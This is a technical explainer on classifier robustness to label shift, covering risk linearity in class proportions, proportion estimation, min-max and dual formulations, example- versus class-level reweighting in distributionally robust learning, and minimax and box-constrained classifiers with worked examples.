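# Robustness to label shift in distributionally robust learning

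## Label shift and worst-case training

A classifier sorts examples into classes, such as X-rays into healthy or ill. It learns from labelled examples, but the class proportions in training usually differ from those in use. Label shift is a change in these proportions while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. Distributionally robust learning prepares for such changes. The learner chooses a family of distributions that might occur in use and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. How well this protects against label shift depends largely on the chosen family.

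*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives an everyday example. A bank uses a model to route customer messages, and sends a message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. When the bank chose that threshold, one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are. Customers still write each kind of message the same way, and the model has not changed.

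Write x for the features of an example (here the text), y for its class, p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in use. Label shift then means that

$$q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Under label shift, the class proportions change to q(y), but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. The probability of a class given the features, p(y|x), therefore changes too. For example, before the outage, a message's wording might have made it equally likely to be a complaint or something else. The outage raises the prior odds of a complaint from 1:9 to 4:6, a factor of six, so the odds for this message rise from 1:1 to 6:1, or about 86% (provided the other kinds of message keep their relative proportions). A model that still uses the old class proportions will give 50%.

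Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, so q(x,y) = q(x)p(y|x). The bank might take on many customers who write long messages, but a message with a given wording is as likely to be a complaint as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, tie the choice between the two assumptions to the direction of causation. Label shift suits problems in which the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems in which the features cause the outcome.

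A third possibility is that the classes themselves change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls a change in p(x|y) at constant class proportions conditional shift. After a real outage, complaints would probably mention a failure that no training message mentioned, so the bank would face label shift and conditional shift together. Iqbal and colleagues separate the two by resampling labelled test sets, and warn that more may change in real deployments. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, notes the criticism that neither label shift nor covariate shift alone is enough for common tasks, and studies a wider family of shifts in which the ratio q(x,y)/p(x,y) is a function of x times a function of y. Any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. If the function of x is constant, only the label shift remains.

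### Risk is linear in the class proportions

Let the class risk R_k be the expected loss of a fixed classifier on examples of class k. It depends on the classifier and on the distribution of features within class k, and label shift alters neither. The risk in use is therefore

$$R(q) = \sum_k q_k R_k ,$$

a weighted sum of numbers that do not move, with the new class proportions as weights. Putting p in place of q gives the training risk.

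A small example, which later sections take up again, has three classes:

| Class | Training proportion | Class risk | Contribution to training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.115 |

The training risk is 0.115. If only class 3 occurs in use, the risk rises to 0.40, about three and a half times as high, and if only class 1 occurs, it falls to 0.05. No label shift can take the risk outside that range. Because the risk is linear in the class probabilities, anyone who has measured the three class risks can calculate the effect of any shift without new data. For example, moving a tenth of the total probability from class 1 to class 3 increases the risk by 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.035.

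That calculation depends only on the differences between class risks. If a classifier has the same risk on every class, label shift does not change its overall risk, even if that risk is high. A class is dangerous because its risk is high, whether or not it was rare in training. In the three-class example the rarest class is also the riskiest, which is common in practice but not necessary. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, has nearly balanced training data and a perfectly balanced validation set. Yet *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had an average error of about 24% and errors of about 80% on some classes. A stream of photographs from those classes alone would raise the error to about 80%, even though the individual photographs would be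 no harder to classify than before.

That is a 2020 result on an old model, but later work still finds a wide spread between classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-50 has 100% accuracy on its best class and 16% on its worst. It also reports results for a fine-tuned vision transformer, a newer type of network, which reached 80.4% overall, 94.5% on the easiest third of the classes and 62.7% on the hardest third. Because error is linear in the class proportions, a shift onto the hardest third would nearly double the transformer's error, from 19.6% to 37.3%. Some of the gap between thirds may be due to chance, since ranking classes by measured accuracy puts the unlucky ones at the bottom. Better models seem to help. Across 326 ImageNet models, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found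 that higher accuracy goes with a smaller gap between the best and worst classes.

Linearity holds for losses averaged over examples, such as the error rate, but not for many other measures of quality. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a medical test that correctly identifies 80% of malignant cases and 90% of benign ones. When the share of malignant cases drops from 50% to 10%, the test's Matthews correlation, a summary of agreement between prediction and truth, falls from 0.70 to 0.56, even though the error rate improves from 15% to 11%. The worst-case methods in this field bound expected loss, so they don't directly guarantee anything about calibration or correlation.

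### What the learner knows about the new proportions

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, the learner knows or assumes the new class proportions and can correct the classifier's outputs or reweight its training data accordingly.

In the second, the learner does not know the proportions but has unlabelled examples from the place of use, which are often enough to estimate them. Suppose the bank's model flags 80% of complaints and 5% of other messages as complaints. Label shift does not change either rate. After the outage the model flags 35% of all messages. If q is the new share of complaints, then 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.35, which gives q = 0.40, so the raw count of 35% would have been too low. The estimator of Lipton and colleagues extends this to many classes by solving a system of linear equations. The coefficients come from the classifier's confusion matrix,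 the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but the method requires that the change really is a label shift, that every class in use also occurred in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. Lecestre (2025), in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, expresses the last requirement in terms of the data by requiring the feature distributions of the classes to be linearly independent. If one class looked exactly like a blend of two others, different proportions could produce identical unlabelled data, and no method could tell the proportions apart.

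Other estimators use the classifier's probabilities. The usual one is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between updating the estimated proportions and the probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends calibrating the classifier first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than EM on two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. A newer problem is that some models have no training proportions to correct from. Iqbal and colleagues encountered this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller, and used its average prediction in place of the missing proportions. EM then reduced Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, but had no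 significant effect on three other datasets. Recalibration on labelled data reduced the error much further.

Worst-case training is for the third situation, in which the learner neither knows the new class proportions nor has anything from which to estimate them. The classifier may have to work from the first day, before any new data exist, or in many places at once. Zhang and colleagues mention a vehicle-detection camera, for which the mix of classes can change continuously as the car crosses a city, so retraining for each new mix is hardly practical. One classifier then has to handle a range of class proportions.

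### The min-max objective

Ordinary training ignores the problem. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard method, picks the parameters θ of the classifier that give the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

If we group the examples by class, this average is the weighted sum from before, with the training proportions as weights. A class with a tenth of the examples therefore has a weight of one tenth.

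Distributionally robust learning replaces the single set of weights with a family of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the wider field, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's work of 1958 on how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The family is the ambiguity set, and it should contain the distributions that are consistent with whatever the learner does know. For label shift it is a set 𝒬 of possible class proportions, and the objective is

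$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \sum_k q_k R_k(\theta).$$

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes the general form of this objective as a game. An imagined adversary picks the distribution in the ambiguity set that maximizes the expected loss, and the learner picks the classifier that minimizes this maximum, called the worst-case risk.

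If 𝒬 contains only the training proportions, the objective reduces to empirical risk minimisation. If 𝒬 contains every possible set of proportions, the adversary puts all the weight on the riskiest class, so the learner minimises the largest class risk, which is 0.40 in the three-class example. This value bounds the risk for any class proportions, but it is usually far too pessimistic because few users expect every example to come from one class. The useful sets lie between these extremes. A learner may set lower and upper bounds on each proportion, or allow only proportions within a given KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of the training proportions.

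Which classifier has the lower worst-case risk depends on the size of the set. Suppose a second classifier has class risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. Its training risk is 0.135, so empirical risk minimisation selects the first, whose training risk is 0.115. If the adversary can move up to a share b of the total probability from one class to another, then for moderate b the worst move is always from class 1 to class 3. This raises the first classifier's risk to 0.115 + 0.35b and the second's to 0.135 + 0.15b, which are equal at b = 0.1. The mathematics does not determine what b should be, but a learner who expects less movement than 0.1 should keep the first classifier, and one who expects more should accept an extra 0.02 of risk on the training distribution and use the second.

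### Prices in place of a search

For any given classifier, finding the worst distribution is an optimisation problem of its own, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem. Duality offers a second route to the answer. Instead of forbidding the adversary to go past a limit, one charges a price for every unit of the limit that the adversary uses, and then looks for the right price. Let d(q,p) measure how far the new proportions are from the old, with d(p,p) = 0, and let b be the limit. Then

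$$\max_{q:\ d(q,p)\le b}\ \sum_k q_k R_k \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda b + \max_{q}\Big[\sum_k q_k R_k - \lambda\, d(q,p)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The maximum on the right is over all class proportions q, without the limit d ≤ b. Every multiplier λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, because any q within the limit incurs a penalty of at most λb, and the first term adds λb. If d is convex in q and b > 0, the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk.

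In the three-class example, let d be the share of probability that has moved, and set the limit b = 0.1. Moving weight from class 1 to class 3 raises the risk by 0.35 per unit. With a penalty of 0.35 per unit moved, the adversary gains nothing by moving, so the inner maximum is the training risk of 0.115, and the bound is 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.115 = 0.15. This matches the direct calculation. A penalty of 0.50 gives a looser bound of 0.165. A penalty of 0.30 is too low, so the adversary moves all the weight from class 1, and the bound is 0.18. The best penalty is the rate at which the worst-case risk grows as b increases. Here, raising b by 0.01 raises the worst-case risk by 0.0035.

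Duality also simplifies training. Training minimises over both θ and the penalty weight, so the two can be optimised together, and for many choices of d the inner maximum has a closed form. When only the class proportions can shift, the adversary searches over just one number per class. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found it computationally demanding to force the adversary back inside the limit at every training step on ImageNet. They penalised the excess instead, having proved that a large enough penalty weight yields the same worst distribution. When the ambiguity set also lets the features shift, the search runs over infinitely many variables. The dual has finitely many variables, though in general infinitely many constraints, and Kuhn and colleagues build most of their tractable reformulations on it.

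## Reweighting examples versus reweighting classes

An adversary that controls only the class proportions chooses one number per class. In much of the work on distributionally robust learning, the adversary instead chooses a weight for every example. Although this adversary can produce many shifts besides changes in class proportions, Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that, when loss is measured by counting errors, training against it favours the same classifier as ordinary training.

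Let w(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y) be the weight that the adversary gives an example. A weight of 3 makes that kind of example three times as common as in training. To limit the adversary, one measures how uneven the weights are with an f-divergence,

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[f(w(x,y))\big],$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If every weight is 1, the divergence is zero. The KL divergence uses f(w) = w log w, and the Pearson divergence uses f(w) = (w − 1)². The ambiguity set is a ball, which contains every distribution q with a divergence of at most δ from p. The adversary can make existing kinds of example more or less common, but it cannot add examples that had no probability in training.

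### Why only the error rate matters

Classification usually ends in a count of errors. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its expected value is the error rate e. Against this loss, the adversary moves weight from right answers to wrong ones. It has no reason to favour one wrong answer over another, because each has a loss of 1, and because f is convex, equal weights use up the least divergence. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, w₁ for wrong answers and w₀ for right ones:

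$$\max_{w_0,\,w_1\ge 0}\ e\,w_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad e\,w_1+(1-e)\,w_0=1,\qquad e f(w_1)+(1-e)f(w_0)\le\delta .$$

The worst-case error depends on the classifier only through its training error e, so two classifiers with the same e have the same worst-case error, whichever examples they get wrong. Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues shows that the worst-case error rises strictly with e until it reaches 1. It stays at 1 for any higher e, so the classifier with the lowest training error is always among the most robust.

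For the Pearson divergence, solving the two constraints gives a worst-case error of

$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With δ = 0.5, a training error of 5% becomes 20.4%, 10% becomes 31.2% and 20% becomes 48.3%. The robust numbers are larger, but they rank classifiers in the same order as the training errors.

This also affects model tuning. Choosing a regularisation strength by worst-case validation error leads to the same choice as using ordinary validation error. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, trained neural networks on four image collections with several robust objectives and tuned each for validation accuracy. Tuning for worst-case error would have led to the same choices. For the Pearson ball, the selected radius on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST was zero, which is ordinary training. Test accuracy was nearly the same for every method.

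Holland also shows that the result does not depend on the f-divergence. The zero-one loss of a fixed classifier takes only two values, so its mean, the error rate e, determines its distribution. Any criterion that penalises larger losses more must therefore rank classifiers by error rate. Such criteria include quantiles of the loss and the tilted risk, an exponentially weighted average that emphasises large losses. A criterion that does not always penalise larger losses can behave differently. For example, the variance of the zero-one loss is e(1 − e), which is zero both for a classifier that is always wrong and for one that is always right.

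### Two classifiers with the same error

Suppose 90% of training examples belong to class 1 and 10% to class 2. Classifier A is good on the common class and bad on the rare one, while classifier B is equally good on both:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on class 1 (share 0.9) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Error on class 2 (share 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Training error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst case, reweighting examples | 0.312 | 0.312 |
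| Worst case, reweighting classes | 0.206 | 0.100 |

Both worst cases use a Pearson ball with δ = 0.5. Within that ball, the adversary can raise the probability of any event from 0.1 to at most 0.312. If it may reweight single examples, it picks the event that the classifier is wrong, which has probability 0.1 for both classifiers. If every example of a class must have the same weight, the best event available is that the example belongs to class 2. The class proportions become 0.688 and 0.312, and A's error rises to

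$$0.688\times 0.05+0.312\times 0.55=0.206 .$$

B's error stays at 0.10, because B has the same error on both classes.

The example-level worst case for B involves no label shift. The adversary multiplies the weight of B's errors by 3.12 and the weight of its right answers by 0.76. Since B makes errors at the same rate in both classes, the class proportions stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and the error within each class rises from 0.10 to 0.312. Applying the same weights to A's errors and right answers raises the share of class 2 to about a fifth, but also raises A's error from 0.05 to 0.18 on class 1 and from 0.55 to 0.83 on class 2. Under label shift, the error within a class cannot change.

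The example-level figure of 0.312 is a valid bound for label shift, because the larger ball contains every change of class proportions with the same divergence, but it gives the learner no reason to prefer B. If B's error were 0.11 on both classes, its example-level worst case would be 0.331, so a learner minimizing the robust objective would choose A. Yet a shift towards class 2 could raise A's error from 0.10 to 0.206 and would leave B's at 0.11.

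### One weight per group

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to make all examples of a group share one weight. The user divides the training data into groups, written z, and assumes that only their frequencies change:

$$q(x,y\mid z)=p(x,y\mid z),\qquad q(z)\neq p(z).$$

If the groups are the class labels, this is label shift: the ambiguity set contains only class proportions, and the objective is the min-max problem over weighted class risks. The two-weight argument no longer applies, because a class risk can be any number between 0 and 1. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate radius, the worst-case risk is the training risk plus a term that grows with the spread of the class risks.

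The groups need not be classes. For example, a flu diagnosis covers types A, B and C, and their mix may change from one winter to the next even if the share of patients with flu does not. Hu and colleagues also suggest grouping by the time or place of collection, reasoning that data gathered together are likely to become more or less common together. The user has to supply the groups because the method does not learn them from the data. Finer groups protect against more kinds of shift but give the adversary more freedom. If every example were its own group, the method would reduce to the example-level ball.

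### Training with a surrogate loss

So far the loss has been the zero-one loss, but almost nobody trains with it. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat elsewhere, so its slope gives an optimiser no direction. Training uses a smoother surrogate, such as cross-entropy. A surrogate takes many values, so the adversary can raise the loss more by putting weight on a confident error than on a narrow one. Robust training with a surrogate might therefore find a different classifier.

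Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues shows that, under strong premises, example-level robust training gives the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, which predicts the most probable class for every x. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and may choose any measurable function, so the model's flexibility is practically unlimited. It also assumes that the function f that defines the divergence is differentiable, and that the surrogate loss treats the classes symmetrically and is classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its expected value over all functions gives the Bayes classifier. The cross-entropy meets these conditions on the loss, as do the logistic, hinge and exponential losses for two classes. With some divergences, the adversary may give certain features no weight, and the theorem then guarantees only that one of the robust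 solutions agrees with the Bayes classifier. With KL and a bounded loss, every solution agrees with it almost everywhere.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that for some features x, the training probabilities are 0.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2, yet the robust classifier predicts class 2. With a calibrated loss, this can happen only if the adversary has made class 2 more probable at x by giving its examples more than 1.5 times the weight of the class 1 examples there. But a classifier that predicts class 2 has a higher loss on class 1 examples, so the adversary could increase the expected loss by moving a little weight at x from class 2 to class 1. That would also make the weights more even, so the new distribution would still be inside the ball. This contradicts the assumption that the original distribution was the worst case, so the classifier cannot predict class 2.

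This step requires the adversary to change the weights at x without changing them anywhere else, which it can't do if all examples of a class share a weight. For example, the class proportions that were worst for classifier A give every class 2 example about 4.1 times the weight of a class 1 example. The best classifier for those proportions predicts class 2 wherever the training probability of class 2 exceeds about 0.20, instead of 0.50. Class reweighting can therefore move the decision boundary even when the model has unlimited flexibility.

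Theorem 3 drops the assumptions of unlimited model flexibility and perfect knowledge of the training distribution. It applies to finite data and to any model with a single real-valued output that can be trained by gradients, including two-class neural networks. At any point where example-level robust training has a gradient of zero, ordinary training with a steeper loss does too. The adversary multiplies each example's contribution to the gradient by a weight that never falls as the example's loss rises. Multiplying the original loss's slope by this weight gives the slope of the steeper loss.

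The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. Its slope is −1/(1 + e^m). In a KL ball, the adversary's weights are proportional to exp(loss/γ), where γ depends on the radius. If γ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1 + e^(−m), and multiplying it by the slope gives −e^(−m), which is the slope of the exponential loss. An example with m = −5 then has about 148 times as much influence on the gradient as an example on the decision boundary, compared with about twice as much under the unweighted logistic loss.

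Under a mild condition that always holds for KL, a steeper version of a convex, margin-based, calibrated loss is also convex and calibrated. Example-level robust training of a two-class model is then ordinary training with another standard kind of loss. The goal is still the best classifier for the training distribution, but training is more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues note that regression is different, since people often use the same loss there for training and evaluation. In that case the steeper loss may provide real robustness, though outliers remain a danger.

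### Where the argument stops

Under Theorem 3, the two surrogates can still pick different classifiers if the model is limited. Holland constructs a case with only two classifiers to choose from. The first is right on most of the data, which lie near the decision boundary, but wrong on an outlier far from it. The second does the opposite. Suppose the outlier has a probability of 0.1 and is twice as far from the boundary as the other data. The first classifier then has an error of 10% and an average logistic loss of 0.52, while the second has an error of 90% and an average loss of 1.92, so ordinary training picks the first. But the first classifier's loss on the outlier is 4.02, while the second's loss never exceeds 2.13. Once the adversary can raise the outlier's probability to about 0.51, which takes a Pearson radius of about 1.9, robust training picks the second classifier, despite its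 90% error on the original data.

Randomising the classifier is a more useful solution. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on the worst fraction α of the examples. For a deterministic classifier with error e, the CVaR of the zero-one loss is the smaller of 1 and e/α, so it gives the same ranking as e. A randomised classifier could instead pick at random, for each prediction, from five classifiers that are each 90% accurate and of which no two are wrong on the same example. Its average error is still 10%, but its expected loss is at most 0.2 on every example, so the average loss on the worst tenth of the examples falls from 1 to 0.2. Randomisation works because the expected loss on an example is no longer restricted to 0 or 1. The method is meant for hard examples of any kind and does not specifically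 address changes in class frequencies.

The argument also depends on the adversary only being able to reweight examples. In a transport ball, the adversary can move examples to new positions, so their distances from the decision boundary matter. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) shows that minimising the worst-case error in such a ball amounts to maximising the CVaR of the distance to misclassification, here the average over the examples with the smallest distances. Two classifiers with the same training error can therefore differ in worst-case error, even if both are deterministic.

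### Experiments with class groups

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, example-level robust training and class-level robust training on eight datasets. All three used linear models with the cross-entropy loss, and the robust methods used a KL ball of radius 0.5. The table gives the error on held-out data in per cent, averaged over 50 random splits. "Worst case" is the largest error under any class proportions in the same ball, which Hu and colleagues call the structural adversarial risk.

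| Dataset | Error: ordinary | Error: example-level | Error: class-level | Worst case: ordinary | Worst case: example-level | Worst case: class-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 20news | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
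| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| mnist | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

On adult, a set of census records, class-level training reduced the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% and raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The resulting model's worst-case error is only 0.4 points above its ordinary error, so changes in class proportions hardly affect its accuracy. Both errors changed more on blood, a set of 748 records, where the worst-case error fell by 25.6 points and the ordinary error rose by 11. On phishing, class-level training did not raise the ordinary error.

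Class-level training helped much less on other datasets. On mnist, the ordinary error rose by 2.7 points and the worst case fell by only 0.6, a poor trade-off for anyone who does not expect a severe shift. On satimage, class-level training added 7 points to the ordinary error and did not improve the worst case (39.6% against 39.5%). The size of the ball may partly explain this failure. A KL ball of radius 0.5 lets the adversary raise an event's probability from 0.1 to almost 0.5, compared with 0.312 for a Pearson ball of the same radius. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Pearson divergence, the worst case on satimage fell from 33.7% to 32.0%, while the ordinary error rose by 3 points.

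Example-level training had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight datasets. By Theorem 1, it therefore also had a higher error under the worst reweighting of examples, which it was meant to reduce. It did better on the worst-case surrogate loss, which on adult was 0.69, compared with 1.28 for ordinary training. A two-class model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every example, so reweighting cannot raise its loss. On blood and fourclass, the average and worst-case surrogate losses were both 0.69. The robust models had probably learned to give probabilities so close to one half that reweighting could barely raise their loss. Probabilities closer to one half reduce the surrogate loss on confident mistakes without correcting them.

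The comparison favours class-level training in one respect, because the evaluation used the same ball as the training. This is a fair test of whether the method achieves its aim, but not of whether real shifts stay inside such a ball. The results also date from 2018 and use linear models, which often cannot improve on one class without getting worse on another. A more flexible model might face a milder trade-off, or might fit the training data so well that every training loss is near zero and the adversary's reweighting has little effect.

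Hu and colleagues also tested groups finer than the classes, using the ten MNIST digits as groups in a two-class problem of odd against even. Robust training reduced the worst-case error over mixes of digits from 22.6% to 19.9% but raised the ordinary error from 13.3% to 17.3%. If sevens replaced ones, the share of odd digits would stay the same, so an adversary that controls only the two class proportions could not represent the change.

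### Doubt about a single label

A method with a similar name deals with a different problem. Zhu, Ying and Yang (2023), in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, start from the fact that some training labels are wrong or debatable. Their adversary works on one example at a time and spreads weights over the labels that the example might have had. Let s_k be the model's score for class k, y the given label and K the number of classes. Leaving out optional margins, the loss for the example is

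$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{k} v_k\,(s_k-s_y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\lambda\log\Big[\frac1K\sum_k \exp\Big(\frac{s_k-s_y}{\lambda}\Big)\Big],$$

where the weights v are non-negative and add up to 1. The parameter λ controls how far they may depart from equal weights. At λ = 1, the loss is the cross-entropy minus a constant, so ordinary training already belongs to this family.

Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the example is labelled as the second class. As λ approaches 0, the adversary puts all its weight on the class with the highest score, and the loss approaches 1. At λ = 1 the loss is 0.31, and as λ grows very large it approaches 0, the average of the three score differences. In this limit, the losses for the three possible labels add up to a constant, which makes the loss tolerant of randomly flipped labels. The paper also proposes a version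 that learns a separate λ for each example, so that training can treat doubtful labels differently from clear ones.

The class proportions do not appear in this loss. After the adversary has chosen its weights, training averages the result over the examples, so each class keeps its training weight. Zhu, Ying and Yang prove that, for any positive finite λ, minimising the KL version with unlimited data and model flexibility ranks the classes for each x in the order of their training probabilities. Label shift can change that order. Only the optional margin can account for unequal classes, since it can be larger for some classes than for others, but the user sets it in advance rather than the adversary.

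## Limits on class proportions

The simplest way to restrict an adversary that controls only the class proportions is to limit each proportion to a range. Narrower ranges lower the worst-case risk and change which classifier is best.

### The minimax classifier

Without limits on the proportions, robust training minimises the largest class risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_k\ R_k(\theta).$$

In statistical decision theory the solution is known as the minimax classifier. To see how it works, suppose each example has one feature x between 0 and 1, with density 2(1 − x) in class 1 and 2x in class 2. High values point to class 2, so the classifier predicts class 2 whenever x exceeds a threshold t. Its class risks are R₁ = (1 − t)² and R₂ = t². If q is the proportion of class 2, the best threshold is t = 1 − q, and the lowest possible risk is

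$$V(q)=(1-q)\,q^2+q\,(1-q)^2=q(1-q).$$

This curve rises from 0 at q = 0 to 0.25 at q = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at q = 1. The risk of a fixed classifier is a straight line in q. If class 2 makes up a tenth of the training data, ordinary training chooses t = 0.9. The class risks are then 0.01 and 0.81, and the line is 0.01 + 0.80q. It touches the curve at q = 0.1, where both equal 0.09, and lies above it everywhere else. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (Wang and Tang, 2012) describes the same geometry for two-class problems in general. The optimal risk is concave in the class proportions, and a classifier's line is tangent to it at the proportions for which that classifier is best. V is concave without special assumptions because it is the minimum of many linear functions, and any such minimum is concave.

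The gap between the line and the curve is the extra error from preparing for the wrong proportions. Here it equals (q − 0.1)², which is 0.04 at q = 0.3 and 0.16 at q = 0.5. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, call this irreducible error because more training data does not reduce it. Their bound on it shrinks as fewer examples have class probabilities between the decision threshold used and the correct one, so wrong proportions do little harm when few examples are ambiguous.

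The flat line has the lowest maximum of all these lines. It touches the curve at its peak, q = 0.5, where t = 0.5 and both class risks are 0.25, so label shift cannot change this classifier's risk. The same argument applies to more classes. If V has a smooth peak at which every class has a positive proportion, moving a little weight from one class to another does not change the risk there to first order, so all the class risks must be equal. The proportions at the peak are the least favourable ones, and the minimax classifier is the best classifier for them.

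### When equal class risks are the wrong goal

A classifier can have equal class risks without being minimax. In the two-class example, a coin toss has a risk of 0.5 on both classes, twice the minimax value. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* states that a classifier with equal class risks is minimax when it also maximises the Bayes risk, which is the optimal risk V.

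In a minimax classifier, all classes with positive weight in the worst case have the same, highest risk, and the others may have any risk up to that level. Suppose the example gains a third class whose features never overlap with those of the other two. The least favourable proportions are now (0.5, 0.5, 0), on the edge of the set, and the best classifier for them can have class risks of 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Equalising these risks would mean deliberately misclassifying a quarter of class 3. The minimax objective has the same value whether the risk on class 3 is 0 or 0.25, so keeping risk low on the easy classes requires a second criterion.

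Sometimes no deterministic classifier can equalise the risks. If the features contain no information, a deterministic classifier must always predict class 1 or always predict class 2, so its worst class risk is 1. Yet for any known proportions, the better of these two classifiers has a risk of at most 0.5. Only a random choice between them can reduce the worst class risk to 0.5. Algorithms that first find the least favourable proportions and then train for them swap the minimum and the maximum, which can underestimate the minimax risk if the learner may not randomise. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, justify the swap for a finite set of deterministic classifiers by the minimax theorem, but in general the theorem requires randomised ones. Their method returns a classifier that is best for the least favourable proportions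 but may not be minimax.

Even when equalising works, it can raise the risk at the training proportions too much. In the two-class example, that risk rises from 0.09 to 0.25. A user who is sure that class 2 will never exceed 30% gains nothing from equalising, because the ordinary classifier also has a risk of 0.25 at q = 0.3.

### A lower and an upper bound for each class

Such a user can state the limit directly. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre require each class proportion to lie between a lower and an upper bound, a restriction that they call a box constraint. They argue that experts can easily supply the numbers, as when a doctor puts a ceiling on the frequency of a disease. In the two-class example, let q lie between 0.05 and 0.30. The curve V rises over this whole range, so the least favourable proportion is 0.30 and the best threshold is 0.7:

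| Classifier | Class risks | Risk at q = 0.1 | Worst risk, q from 0.05 to 0.30 | Worst risk, any q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (t = 0.9) | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Bounded (t = 0.7) | 0.09, 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Minimax (t = 0.5) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bounded classifier is the best of the three when the class proportions stay within the bounds. However, its risk differs greatly between classes, so if the bound is wrong and every example comes from class 2, the classifier's risk rises to 0.49.

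For a fixed classifier and any number of classes, the adversary's problem is a linear program:

$$\max_q\ \sum_k q_kR_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad l_k\le q_k\le u_k,\quad \sum_k q_k=1.$$

The set is non-empty if the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. To obtain the dual, keep the bounds but replace the requirement that the proportions add up to 1 with a price ν per unit of probability. The adversary pays ν for each unit that it uses and receives ν back once:

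$$\nu+\sum_k\ \max_{l_k\le q_k\le u_k} q_k\,(R_k-\nu).$$

Each class is now a separate problem. If its risk is above ν, the adversary gains from every unit and takes the upper bound u_k. If its risk is below ν, every unit loses money and the adversary takes the lower bound l_k. Writing (a)₊ for the larger of a and 0, the worst-case risk is

$$\min_\nu\ \Big\{\nu+\sum_k\big[u_k(R_k-\nu)_+-l_k(\nu-R_k)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

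Any ν gives an upper bound, because proportions that add up to 1 incur a total penalty of exactly ν, which the added constant ν cancels. By linear-programming duality, the lowest of these bounds is exact.

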